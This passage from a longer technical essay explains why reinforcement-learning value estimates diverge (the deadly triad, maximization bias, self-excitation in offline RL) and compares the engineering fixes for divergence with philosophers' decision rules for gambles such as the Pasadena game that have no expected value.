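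This seems a serious problem for an agent that acts on other people's behalf. A defender of bounded utility can reply that Harsanyi's axioms support an unbounded sum of welfare only when gambles have finitely many outcomes. Extending his independence axiom to gambles with infinitely many outcomes rules out St. Petersburg-style preferences, including those of an agent that maximizes expected total welfare without a limit.

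## How value estimates diverge in reinforcement learning

If utility is bounded, every gamble has an expected utility, but a program that has to learn this number can still estimate it badly, like the critic that outputs 5,000 when no true value exceeds 100. This can happen because critics usually learn from their own predictions.

### Learning an estimate from another estimate

A program could learn the value of a situation by waiting until the end of each run and adding up the discounted rewards. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by comparing successive predictions. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) gives the example of someone who predicts every day where a stock index will stand at the end of the year. If today's prediction is much lower than yesterday's, yesterday's was probably too high, and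 the forecaster can correct it without waiting for the year to end.

After moving from situation s to situation s′ and receiving reward R, the program calculates a target from its current estimate V(s′) and the discount factor γ:

target = R + γV(s′)

It then moves its estimate for s part of the way towards the target:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(target − V(s))

The step size α sets how far the estimate V(s) moves toward its target, R + γV(s′). If V(s) is 10, R is 1, V(s′) is 12, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1, the target is 12.88 and the new estimate is 10.29. Using one estimate in the target for another is called bootstrapping. It saves time and memory, but an error in V(s′) passes into V(s).

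A program can keep a separate estimate for each situation only if there are few situations. Otherwise it calculates all its estimates from a shared set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Correcting one estimate requires changing the weights, which changes other estimates too.

### A two-state example

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, discuss counterexamples that show how value estimates can diverge. One has become a standard illustration. In a simple version, a program in state A always moves to state B and stays there forever. Every reward is 0, so both states have a true value of 0. The program has a single weight, w, and estimates the value of A as w and the value of B as 2w. Both estimates are correct when w is 0.

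Suppose w starts at 1 and the program updates only its estimate for A. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which is 0.98 above the current estimate. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 1.098. But this also raises the estimate for B to 2.196, so the next target is 2.174 and the gap is wider than before. In general,

w ← w + 0.1(0.99 × 2w − w) = 1.098w,

so the weight grows by 9.8 per cent with every update.

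| Updates | Estimate for A | Target for A | True value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.98 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.098 | 2.17 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 5.04 | 0 |
| 50 | 107 | 212 | 0 |
| 100 | 11,500 | 22,700 | 0 |

A smaller step size only slows the growth. With a step size of 0.01, the weight still grows by 0.98 per cent per update. The weight grows for any discount factor above 1/2, because the target for A is then further from 0 than the estimate.

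Updating B has the opposite effect, but a much weaker one. The target for B is 1.98w and the estimate is 2w, so each update of B lowers w by 0.4 per cent, and it takes about 24 of them to undo one update of A. *TD Convergence* (2023) analyses the same trade-off in a version where each step in B has a small chance of ending the run. In that version, some division of updates between the two states always leads to convergence, but A's share has to shrink as the discount factor rises.

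### What each of the three ingredients contributes

The example combines function approximation (calculating many estimates from shared weights), bootstrapping, and off-policy learning (learning about one policy from data that another policy produced). In their textbook, Sutton and Barto call this combination the "deadly triad". Removing any one of the three stops the growth.

| What the program does | Estimate for A after 100 updates |
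|---|---|
| Combines all three and updates only A | 11,500 |
| Uses the actual total reward as the target, without bootstrapping | 0.00003 |
| Stores separate estimates for A and B, without a shared weight | 1.98 |
| Updates A once and then B 99 times, as in an actual run | 0.74 and still falling |

The shared weight makes B's estimate rise whenever A's does, and bootstrapping then raises A's target. Off-policy learning leaves out the updates to B that would have lowered the weight. Without the shared weight, A's estimate would stop at 1.98, though it would still be wrong because nothing corrects B's initial value of 2.

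Sutton and colleagues describe a more natural case than skipping B entirely. A program moves left to A or right to B at random while trying to learn the value of always moving right. It ignores its leftward moves, which the policy it is evaluating would never make, so it updates the two states equally often. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a weight of 10, an update of A raises the weight by 1.6, while an update of B lowers it by only 0.8.

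A program that follows the policy it is evaluating can't avoid having its estimates corrected this way. After it enters a state with a high estimate, it has to continue under the same policy, and the estimates come down if the expected rewards don't arrive. In the left-and-right example, by contrast, the program can leave B by moving left, and it learns nothing from that move.

Divergence seems to depend mostly on how often the program updates each state, rather than on which policy produced the data. *Selective Credit Assignment* (2022) shows that a program learning from its own policy's data can diverge in a similar two-state example if its designers weight only the first state's updates.

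Leemon Baird published a well-known example of divergence in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts it with TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's successful backgammon program, which also used bootstrapping and function approximation but learned about the same policy it was playing. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* say of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning that "Any two are OK, but not all three". This is a good guide for linear estimates, which are weighted sums of a situation's features. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that such estimates converge with probability one if the program updates them along a single endless run. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and one of their counterexamples uses nonlinear estimates.

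The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games in the 2010s, has all three ingredients. It uses a neural network, bootstraps, and learns from stored experience that may not match its current policy (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### Maximization bias

DQN is a form of Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. Its target assumes that the program will take the action with the highest estimate in the next situation:

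target = R + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Taking the highest of several noisy value estimates also introduces error. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and their estimates contain independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The errors average 0, but the highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.82. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives this average for m actions as (m − 1)/(m + 1).

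They also proved that overestimation doesn't require random errors. If m actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With errors of 1, 1, 1 and −3, for example, C is 3 and the highest estimate is too high by 1.

Bootstrapping makes the bias accumulate. If the maximum is too high by 0.82 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the overestimate e settles at about 81, the solution of e = 0.99(e + 0.82). That error is finite, though huge when no true value exceeds 100. If the errors instead grow in proportion to the estimates, the estimates can grow without limit. With the same discount factor, this happens once the maximum is too high by slightly more than 1 per cent at each step.

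Overestimation wouldn't change an agent's choices if every estimate were too high by the same amount, but in practice the errors differ between actions. On two Atari games where DQN's overestimates were extreme, its scores fell when the overestimation began. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out in *Deep Double Q-learning* that the bias persists even in Double DQN, the correction that van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proposed, which uses one network to choose the next action and a related one to evaluate it.

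### What happened in 57 Atari games

DQN combines all three ingredients and still learned to play, so researchers wanted to know how often such systems diverge. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They combined four ways of calculating the target, three bootstrapping lengths, seven ways of sampling stored experience and four network sizes, and ran each of the 336 resulting settings three times on every game.

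The reward limits and discounting again kept every true value between −100 and 100. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues defined soft divergence as a value estimate outside that range, whether or not it kept growing.

Soft divergence occurred in 61 per cent of runs with plain Q-learning and 33 per cent with a variant called inverse double Q-learning. The variant uses an older copy of the network to choose the next action but takes that action's value from the network being trained. This reduces maximization bias, but the target still changes with every update. The drop suggests that maximization bias causes much of the problem, although a third of the variant's runs still exceeded the limit.

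The other comparisons mostly fitted the theory. A program can bootstrap less by counting the actual rewards from several steps before it adds an estimate. Plain Q-learning exceeded the limit in 94 per cent of runs when it counted one step of rewards and in 21 per cent when it counted ten. Replaying surprising experiences more often, which moves the data further from what the current policy would produce, raised the share of plain Q-learning runs that exceeded the limit from 52 to 77 per cent.

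Network size was the exception. Soft divergence in plain Q-learning rose from 53 per cent with small networks to 67 per cent with larger ones. The researchers had expected larger networks to be more stable because they could store each estimate almost separately, as a table does.

The estimates often passed a million, but they typically fell back below 100, and no run produced a non-numeric value. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues found a similar recovery in the two-state example after adding a second adjustable number, u, which made the estimates w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). These estimates grew very large and then returned to 0.

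This is good evidence that unlimited growth was rare in systems of that kind early in training. Each run lasted only about 20 million frames, a tenth as long as the DQN runs in the 2015 work. Runs with unrealistic estimates usually scored worse, so soft divergence mattered even before it became extreme. A few plain Q-learning runs played reasonably well with estimates of around 1,000, though, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

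### When an update stops shrinking errors

An update is a contraction if it multiplies the distance between any two sets of estimates by at most a fixed factor below 1. If a program stores every estimate in a table, has an accurate model of its environment and updates all the entries at once, its update is a contraction whose factor is the discount factor, γ. When γ is 0.99, a largest error of 100 shrinks to at most 99 after one round, about 98 after two and about 0.004 after a thousand.

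*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) asks when a neural network loses this property. For small steps, its estimates change roughly as follows:

new estimates = old estimates + αKD(targets − old estimates)

In the formula, D represents how often the program updates each estimate, and K represents how far updating one estimate moves each of the others. Function approximation therefore appears in K, the source of the data in D, and bootstrapping in the targets.

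In the two-state example, an update of A moves B's estimate twice as far as A's own, according to K, and B gets no updates of its own under D. The update of A therefore adds 0.098w to A's estimate and 0.196w to B's, moving both further from 0.

The paper gives a condition that guarantees a contraction. With a discount factor of 0.99, the combined effect of all other updates on an estimate must be less than about half a per cent of the effect of its own updates. The paper acknowledges that this is extremely restrictive, and many programs that break the condition still learn well. Breaking it is a reason to expect trouble, but doesn't prove that the estimates will diverge.

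The analysis also explains how two moderate faults, missing data and excessive generalization, can combine. If a program has no data on some action, it never corrects that action's estimate directly. When the network generalizes little, the estimate stays near its starting value, which may be wrong but doesn't keep growing. A network that generalizes too much might raise the estimate whenever it raises those for familiar actions. Bootstrapping then passes the increase back to the familiar actions, and the cycle repeats.

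### Why training on fixed data can run away

This cycle is especially dangerous in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of records and can't try an action to check its estimate. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) call the process self-excitation in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*.

They measure it with the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. For a single recorded action x followed by the program's preferred next action x*, it is

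γK(x*, x) − K(x, x),

where K(x*, x) is how strongly an update of x moves the estimate for x*. If the result is positive, each update moves the target further than the estimate. In the two-state example it is 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98, and multiplying by the step size of 0.1 gives the growth rate of 9.8 per cent. For a whole dataset, SEEM is the largest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix, which gives the growth rate of the pattern of errors that grows fastest.

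Neural networks tend to have a positive SEEM because of how they extrapolate. Far from the data, the standard networks Yue and colleagues studied are almost linear, so a small change near the data can become a larger change far away. In one of their examples, raising the network's output at (0.1, 0.2) raised its output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. The program then comes to choose extreme actions, whose estimates it can't check, and uses those estimates as targets.

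The theory also predicts how fast the estimates grow, which depends on the network and on the method that adjusts its weights.

| System | Growth of the error once it diverges |
|---|---|
| Two-state example with one weight | By a fixed percentage per update |
| Two-layer network with plain gradient descent | Towards infinity at a finite step |
| Three-layer network with the Adam optimizer | In proportion to the cube of the number of steps |

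Plain gradient descent produces the fastest growth because larger weights make the network more sensitive to further changes. One divided by the error then falls in a straight line. Yue and colleagues fitted this line to steps 450 to 500 of a training run and predicted that the line would reach zero at step 605. The network collapsed at that step, with its outputs and weights becoming non-numeric.

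Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales the steps so that the weights grow only in proportion to the number of steps. The estimates of a three-layer network then grow with the cube of that number. At this rate, growing from 100 to 10³⁸, close to the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold, would take a trillion times as many steps. This may help explain why no run in the Atari study, which also used Adam, became non-numeric, but it doesn't explain why most of the Atari estimates came back down.

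SEEM also predicted which runs would diverge. In experiments with different discount factors, the runs with a positive SEEM later produced value estimates above a million. Divergence was more likely at higher discount factors, as the formula implies.

The theory assumes that the program's preferred actions and the pattern of influence between estimates eventually settle. They did in all of the experiments, but Yue and colleagues don't fully understand why. The theory also leaves out the slowly changing targets that many systems use, and it doesn't cover programs that keep collecting new data.

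### Many updates on little data

Programs that do collect new data can run into a similar problem if they train for too long between observations. Researchers often make many updates per observation because real or simulated experience takes a lot of resources to collect. Earlier work had found that this could ruin later learning, and suggested that the programs were overfitting their first experiences.

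In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024), Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment behind that claim. They collected 1,000 random observations in a simulated task where a robot finger spins an object, then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before letting the program collect more. More updates led to larger value estimates and worse performance afterwards. The programs could often still learn, but they first had to unlearn the extreme estimates, which took a long time.

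The estimates were wrong even for observations in the training data. A program that had merely overfitted its early data would have got those right, so this is strong evidence against overfitting as the main explanation.

Hussing and colleagues think the problem starts when the critic overestimates actions missing from the data. The resulting errors cause large changes to the weights. Adam's momentum carries part of each change into later updates, which keeps pushing the estimates up. When they made the program choose actions close to the recorded ones, the divergence became much smaller but didn't disappear. The system already used the lower of two critics' estimates, a standard remedy for maximization bias, so this bias is unlikely to be the whole cause.

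Estimates also diverged outside this artificial test, during ordinary training on a simulated running task with 32 updates per observation, sometimes long after training began. This suggests that the amount of experience matters less than how well it covers the available actions.

### Three mechanisms that reinforce one another

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes instability to interacting faults in the targets, the estimates and the network's weights.

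A reward can start a feedback loop between a program's value estimates and the targets used to update them. Suppose a program moves left and earns a reward of 1. The update raises its estimate for moving left, and because the next screen looks similar, it also raises the estimate for moving left there. The program is then more likely to use that second estimate in its target, which raises the first estimate again.

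If this repeats, the estimate follows Q ← r + γQ and approaches r/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. If no further reward was available, the true value was 1, so the estimate could be almost a hundred times too high without meeting the Atari study's definition of soft divergence.

The paper's evidence for the trap comes from the Atari game *Alien*. The program's preferred next action matched its last action much more often than it would have if its preferences had been spread evenly over the 18 possible actions. This fits the explanation but isn't conclusive, because continuing in the same direction is often a good move.

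Noise in the estimates can also lead to poor choices even when it doesn't bias them. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9.9, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A program that picks the action with the higher estimate will choose the worse one about 24 per cent of the time. Its choices determine what data it collects, so poor choices can make it slower to correct its estimates.

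Finally, repeated training on the same data can make a few weights much larger than the rest. Chen and colleagues found that this imbalance grew faster when the program reused its data more. The imbalance doesn't necessarily make the value estimates diverge, but it may make the network adapt more slowly when its targets change. The three faults can therefore prolong one another, although the experiments don't measure how much each contributes to a typical failure.

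### A correct value that the learner misses

In all of these failures, unlike in the Pasadena game, the correct value is well defined. In the two-state example, every reward is 0, so the total is 0 regardless of the order in which the rewards are added. The program can represent this value exactly by setting w to 0. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the correct answer in such an example as a "repelling equilibrium". If w starts at exactly 0, it stays there, but if it starts at 0.001 and the program updates only A, it passes 100 after 124 updates.

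How often the program updates each state determines whether it finds the correct value, but doesn't change that value. In the Pasadena game, reordering the terms in the expected-value sum changes the total, so there is no correct expected value for a better learning rule to find.

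## How engineers contain diverging value estimates, and what their fixes share with the decision rules

When a program fails to find a value that exists, engineers can change how it updates its estimates, change the network that produces them, limit the numbers it works with, or lower its estimates for actions missing from its data. Most working systems combine several of these fixes. Some fixes closely resemble the philosophers' rules for gambles without an expected value, and a few also change which policy the program ranks highest.

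### Repairing the learning rule

In the two-state example, the estimate for A never reaches its target because each update also raises the target. A target network is a copy of the critic whose weights stay fixed for a while, and the program calculates its targets from this copy. DQN overwrites the copy with the current weights at regular intervals. Other systems move the copy's weights slightly towards the current ones after every update.

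The table shows the effect of periodic copying when the program updates only A. The estimate starts at 1, the step size is 0.1, and the true value is 0.

| Program refreshes the copy | Estimate for A after 100 updates | After 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| After every update (no delay) | 11,500 | 4 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Every 10 updates | 139 | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Every 100 updates | 1.98 | 926 |

As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, a target network slows the divergence in this example but doesn't stop it. It helped more in their Atari experiments, where double Q-learning with a target network exceeded the limit of 100 in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with 61 per cent for plain Q-learning. Theory also suggests that a target network may not be enough on its own. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) describes an earlier stability guarantee for linear estimates that also relied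 on truncation.

Delay has a drawback, because an old copy leaves out what the program has learned since. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this problem by emphasizing stored experiences on which the copy and the current network nearly agree. On the Atari-10 benchmark, this raised the median peak score by 38 per cent and added less than 4 per cent to the running time. Game scores are only indirect evidence of how far the value estimates strayed.

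Double estimates address maximization bias. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) explains that the popular methods SAC and TD3, unlike Double DQN, train two critics and use the lower estimate as the target. Engineers call this a clipped double estimate.

In the earlier example with ten equally good actions, a single critic overestimates the action it rates highest by 0.82 on average. If a second critic has independent errors of the same kind, the lower of the two estimates for that action is only 0.02 too low on average. If only one action is available, there is no maximization bias to correct, and the lower estimate is 0.33 too low on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, bootstrapping would turn this into an underestimate of 33.

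Hussing and colleagues found signs of this problem on a simulated hopping task, where a stabilized program learned better with one critic than with two. On some other tasks, a single critic made learning unstable.

Longer returns reduce bootstrapping, because a target that includes n steps of rewards multiplies the estimate by the discount factor n times. In the two-state example, using ten steps reduces the growth per update only from 9.8 to 8.1 per cent, and the estimate shrinks only with 69 steps or more. Ten steps were much more effective in the Atari study, probably because real games rarely combine shared weights and missing updates as badly as the example does. However, longer sums of rewards are noisier.

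Gradient-corrected updates address the cause more directly. An ordinary update treats the target as fixed, although changing the weights changes the target too. The corrected version learns a second quantity that predicts the current error, and uses it to subtract the part of the update that would push the target further away. In the two-state example, if that prediction is accurate, the update becomes

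w ← w + 0.1(0.98w − 1.98 × 0.98w) = 0.904w,

so the estimate falls to 0.00004 after 100 updates. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) sets out a version for neural networks, with separate rules for the final layer and the layers before it. Corrections of this kind have the best theoretical support of the fixes in this group, but van Hasselt and colleagues noted in 2018 that few practitioners used them.

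### Constraining the network

Hussing and colleagues limit how far a critic can extrapolate. A critic's last hidden layer produces a list of numbers, and the final layer multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Before the final layer does this, their method, output feature normalization, divides the list by its length (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers), which makes its length 1. The estimate then can't exceed the length of the final layer's list of weights. If that length is 50, no action can get an estimate above 50, however unfamiliar it is. The weights can still grow, so the ceiling isn't fixed in advance.

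In the earlier experiment with 100,000 updates on 1,000 observations, the normalized critic did not diverge, and the program began to improve as soon as it could collect new data. Two standard methods, weight decay (pulling all weights towards zero) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), reduced the divergence but didn't prevent it.

The same researchers compared normalization with resets, in which the program periodically discards its weights and retrains on its stored experience. Across a standard set of simulated control tasks, a normalized program making 8 updates per observation had about the same average return as an ordinary one making 32 updates with resets. On several tasks with a simulated dog, resets alone did no better than a random policy. A reset can't help much if the program hasn't yet collected useful experience.

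Adding resets to the normalized program at 32 updates improved it further, so divergence was not its only problem. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that resets also helped in all six paired runs on a simulated running task where no critic had diverged.

Layer normalization, a common alternative, shifts and rescales the numbers in a layer for each input so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This prevents the unlimited growth in the layer's output far from the data that drives the self-excitation Yue and colleagues described.

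*What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested critics for programs that learn small corrections to an existing policy. On a peg-insertion task, the critic without normalization failed almost entirely at all four correction sizes. Layer normalization and a method that scales vectors to a fixed length both worked well, with little difference between them.

Stable estimates don't guarantee good choices. In a trial by Bu and colleagues, layer normalization cut the number of runs with exploding critics from 17 of 32 to none, but it also lowered the median return. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) studied programs that choose actions with a small network and tend to underestimate values. Many of the constraints tested on the critic reduced the underestimation but did little to improve performance.

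Batch normalization rescales each number using its average and spread across a batch of training examples. Researchers have often reported that it harms programs that choose from a fixed list of actions. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the failures to how programs apply it, including using stored averages to calculate targets. Using the current batch's averages let one program learn stably with an update-to-data ratio of up to 12. On 26 Atari games, the best version performed about as well as layer normalization over training as a whole and finished with a higher score.

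### Bounding targets and values

When every true value lies between −100 and 100, as in the Atari study, a program can clip its targets to that range without moving any target further from its true value.

But it doesn't make the estimate correct. In the two-state example, A's estimate rises until its target reaches the limit of 100, then settles there instead of at the correct value, 0. How well the fix works depends on how accurately the designer knows the highest possible value. A designer who knew that this task never gives any reward could set the limit at 0 and fix the problem.

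Chen and colleagues calculate a tighter limit from experience. Their program follows the actions it currently prefers and uses the largest discounted return it observes as an upper bound on its targets. This bound may be too low. If the program's preferred actions earn at most 3 but a better policy would earn 10, the bound excludes the correct value until the program finds better actions.

Another method, C51, predicts a probability for each of 51 values spaced across a fixed range. Its estimate is the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't leave the range. If the designers choose a range from −10 to 10, actions worth 30 and 50 can both appear to be worth 10.

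Some programs limit how much an error can change the estimate in each update. With the Huber loss, which DQN used, an error above a set threshold changes the estimate no more than an error at the threshold. This limits the effect of a single extreme target, but it also makes rare large rewards count for less. If an action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, its expected value is 1, but with a threshold of 1 the estimate settles at 0.11.

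### Clipping rewards

Clipping rewards changes the task itself. Suppose one path gives a single reward of 10, and another gives three rewards of 1. Ignoring discounting, the first path totals 10 and the second totals 3. If each reward is clipped to at most 1, the first path totals 1 and the second still totals 3, so the second path becomes the better choice.

| Path | Rewards | Total | Total after clipping each reward at 1 |
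|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Right | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

Clipping changes the best policy from left to right. A perfect critic would then predict 1 for the left path and 3 for the right, so better estimates can't correct the change. Chen and colleagues train on only the sign of each reward, which also makes the right path look better and exaggerates small rewards, since 0.1 counts as 1.

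Clipping can still let a program learn a task it otherwise couldn't. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) trained a program to balance a simulated two-link arm called Pendubot. The reward included a penalty equal to the sum of the squared joint speeds, and in one version they capped this penalty at 4.

| Speed penalty | Critic's mean squared error | Longest balance in tests, on average |
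|---|---|---|
| Full | 26,500,000 | 0.018 seconds |
| Capped at 4 | 1,040 | 5.72 seconds |
| None | 320 | 6.87 seconds |

These figures come from one training run of each version, although the cap also helped across five runs. Smaller targets explain part of the fall in error. After taking square roots, the typical error fell from about 5,100 to 32, while the average target shrank from −928 to −245. The improvement in balancing is better evidence that the cap helped.

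The program did best with no speed penalty, so the cap mostly undid the damage from a term the designers didn't need. With the cap, an arm whose squared speeds add up to 5 gets the same penalty as one whose squared speeds add up to 500. That caused no trouble here, but it would matter if high speeds could break the arm.

### Compressing the scale, and numerical overflow

A program can also learn the logarithm of a value, which turns very large numbers into manageable ones. The result depends on whether it takes the average before or after the logarithm. Suppose an action pays 0 or 100 with equal probability. If the program learns the average of log(1 + payoff) and converts back, it gets about 9 instead of 50. It would then choose a guaranteed payoff of 20 over this action.

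Logarithms are most useful when the quantity to be learned is itself an exponential. Some risk-sensitive programs maximize

(1/β) log E[e^(β × total reward)],

where a negative β makes the program avoid risk and a positive β makes it seek risk. For an equal chance of 0 or 10, the formula gives 0.69 when β is −1 and 9.31 when β is 1. As β approaches 0, it approaches the ordinary expected value of 5.

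Programs usually learn this quantity by estimating the exponential inside the brackets. With a reward of 1 per step and β at 1, that exponential becomes too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic after 89 steps. With β at −1, it rounds to zero after about 104 steps. The true total is then only about 100, but the program can no longer represent the number it uses to calculate its choices.

*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) demonstrates the problem on CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The direct method learned an optimal policy at only one of the four β settings tested (−1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1). This failure can occur without shared weights. On a 10-by-10 grid with β at −10, a program stored its values in a table, but they also exploded and it never reached its destination.

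Their cure is to have the network output the exponent. The updates still contain exponentials, however. If the current exponent is x and the target's is y, the size of the update depends on

eˣ(eˣ − eʸ).

With x at 100 and y at 101, this is about −10⁸⁷. Granados and Pacheco factor out the largest power, e²⁰¹, which leaves −0.63. They then subtract a constant from the exponent 201 to bring that power down to a usable size, and clip the result. The program still compares exponentials rather than logarithms, so apart from the clipping, it averages before taking the logarithm, as the formula requires.

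With these changes, the program learned optimal policies at all four values of β. It also did better than an earlier risk-sensitive method on three simulated robot tasks with noisy regions. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their changes may not be enough in every setting.

Working in logarithms helps only if the exponential has a finite expected value. Suppose a prize exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, so its ordinary expected value is 1. When β is 1, the exponential of the prize exceeds any amount y above 1 with probability 1/y. Its expected value is therefore infinite, like that of the long-tailed prize in the discussion of truncation. A program that estimated the formula's value from samples would still return a finite number. That number would typically rise by less than 1 between a thousand samples and a million, so it could easily seem to have converged.

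### Pessimism about unseen actions

The remaining fixes target actions that don't appear in the data. Some lower the program's value estimates for those actions, and others penalize the program for choosing actions far from the recorded ones.

Suppose the critic's estimate rises by 10 for every unit of distance between an action and the recorded one, and the penalty is 20 times the squared distance. The program moves a quarter of a unit away. If a diverging critic raises the slope from 10 to 100, the program moves 2.5 units away under the same penalty. This may help explain why keeping actions close to the data made divergence much smaller in Hussing and colleagues' experiment but didn't end it.

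The experiment used the penalty only during the long stretch of updates without new data. Keeping it on throughout training made the program worse at exploring, and in practice nobody knows in advance when divergence will start. Pessimism therefore seems better suited to programs that learn from fixed records and can't explore anyway. One experiment on one task is thin evidence for how well pessimism works in general.

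### How the fixes compare with the decision rules

| Engineering fix | Closest decision rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping rewards | Bounded utility | Limits each reward separately, not the total |
| Fixed value range | Truncation at a chosen size | Moves extreme payoffs to the edge of the range instead of leaving them out |
| Learning the average logarithm | Daniel Bernoulli's utility for money | Usually an unintended side effect |
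| Longer returns | Weak expectation | Averages observed totals whose expected value already exists |
| Predicting differences in value | Relative expectation | The separate values also exist |
| Pessimism about unseen actions | Choquet integral | More data could replace the pessimistic guess |
| Target networks, double estimates, gradient correction, normalization, resets | None | Change only how the program estimates |

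Reward clipping resembles bounded utility but is harder to defend. The bounded function v/(|v| + k) applies to the total payoff and always rises with it, so a certain 10 ranks above a certain 3 for every k. Clipping each reward reverses that ranking, even though the larger total dominates the smaller one. The result also depends on how the task divides its payoffs. If the left path gave its 10 as ten rewards of 1, clipping would leave it unchanged. Probability thresholds have a similar weakness, since splitting an outcome into less probable parts can change whether the agent counts it.

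Using a fixed value range is like truncating a gamble at a chosen size, because both require choosing a cut-off. Clipping targets at the true cap doesn't require that choice, since the cap follows from the rewards and the discount factor. It removes only values that are known to be impossible, whereas truncating the Pasadena game discards part of the gamble.

Chen and colleagues also describe TQC, a method that drops the highest of a critic's predicted returns to counter overestimation. This resembles tail discounting but removes only the upper tail, which is reasonable when most errors are overestimates. The same cut in an actual Aquila game would leave finite gains and infinite losses, so the game's value would be minus infinity.

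Whether an agent uses the Choquet integral or pessimism about unseen actions, it assumes the worst about what it doesn't know. With bounded utility, that worst case is a definite number, but a pessimistic critic's penalty depends on a setting its designers have to choose.

Target networks don't resemble any of the decision rules, because they fix how a value is estimated without changing which value is being estimated. An agent facing the Pasadena game knows every payoff and probability, so it has no target that moves when it updates an estimate. Delaying its calculation wouldn't determine the order in which to add the terms.

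### What would happen to a truly undefined value

If a program with some of these fixes met a reward whose expected value was undefined, no true cap would exist, so any limit on the values would be one its designers had picked. The table gives the value the program would learn for a single payoff from each game if it replaced every payoff outside the range with the nearest limit.

| Range | Pasadena game | Aquila game |
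|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| −100 to 100 | 0.68 | 0 |
| −100 to 200 | 0.74 | 3.4 |
| −200 to 100 | 0.65 | −3.4 |
| −100 to 1,000 | 0.82 | 17.9 |

The system would return a finite estimate with little apparent uncertainty, but the cut-off would determine its value. With a range from −100 to 200, the average of a million Aquila payoffs would usually lie within 0.1 of 3.4. Several critics trained separately with the same range would also produce that number. More data would make the estimate more precise but no less dependent on the range.

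The choice of range could also change what the program does. If a Pasadena ticket cost 0.5, a program that clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 would decline it, but it would buy the ticket with any of the other four ranges. In the Aquila game, swapping the two limits would make the program decline a gamble it would otherwise take.

Target networks and double estimates set no cut-off, so the value estimate for the Aquila game would not settle. With a step size of 0.1, a single payoff of a million would move the estimate by about 100,000, and payoffs of that size would keep occurring. The Huber loss would hide these jumps. With its limit at 1, the estimate for the Pasadena game would settle around 1.67, more than twice the ln 2 that most of the philosophers' rules give. It would stay there even if every loss were a million times larger.

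## Which rules a trained system could follow

A program that faces a gamble without an expected value needs a rule for choosing, because better value estimates don't help. Some rules require information that a learning system rarely has. The tests in the table include Wilkinson's five cases about the far future.

| Rule | What the system must have | What it decides | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
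| Relative expectation, matched by state | Both options' payoffs in each state | Altadena over Pasadena on shared tosses | No ranking if the games use separate coins |
| Relative expectation, matched by rank | Each option's full distribution | Altadena over Pasadena; Wilkinson's first three cases | Can't rank changes in extinction risk |
| Weak expectation | Samples, if the tails are thin enough | Pasadena against any sure payoff; none of Wilkinson's cases | The Agnesi and Aquila games have none |
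| Principal value | Full distribution | Pasadena, Agnesi or Aquila against any sure payoff | Breaks down when tails are unstable |
| Invariant value of the difference | Full distribution | All five of Wilkinson's cases | Violates Independence |
| Tail discounting | The distribution between two chosen levels | Every case | The chosen levels can determine the answer |
| Stochastic dominance | Full distribution | Altadena over Pasadena; Wilkinson's first three cases | Can't rank Pasadena against any sure payoff |
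| Bounded utility | Samples and a chosen bound | Every case | The scale of the bound can determine the answer |

Designers can write down the full distribution of a coin game, but a system that learns from experience has only samples, which don't show how the tail behaves beyond the largest one. Such a system can only approximate the rules that need a full distribution. Tail discounting and bounded utility are easier to build because they limit how much the far tail matters. A critic with a fixed value range already applies a bound, although its designers may not have chosen that bound with gambles like the coin game in mind.

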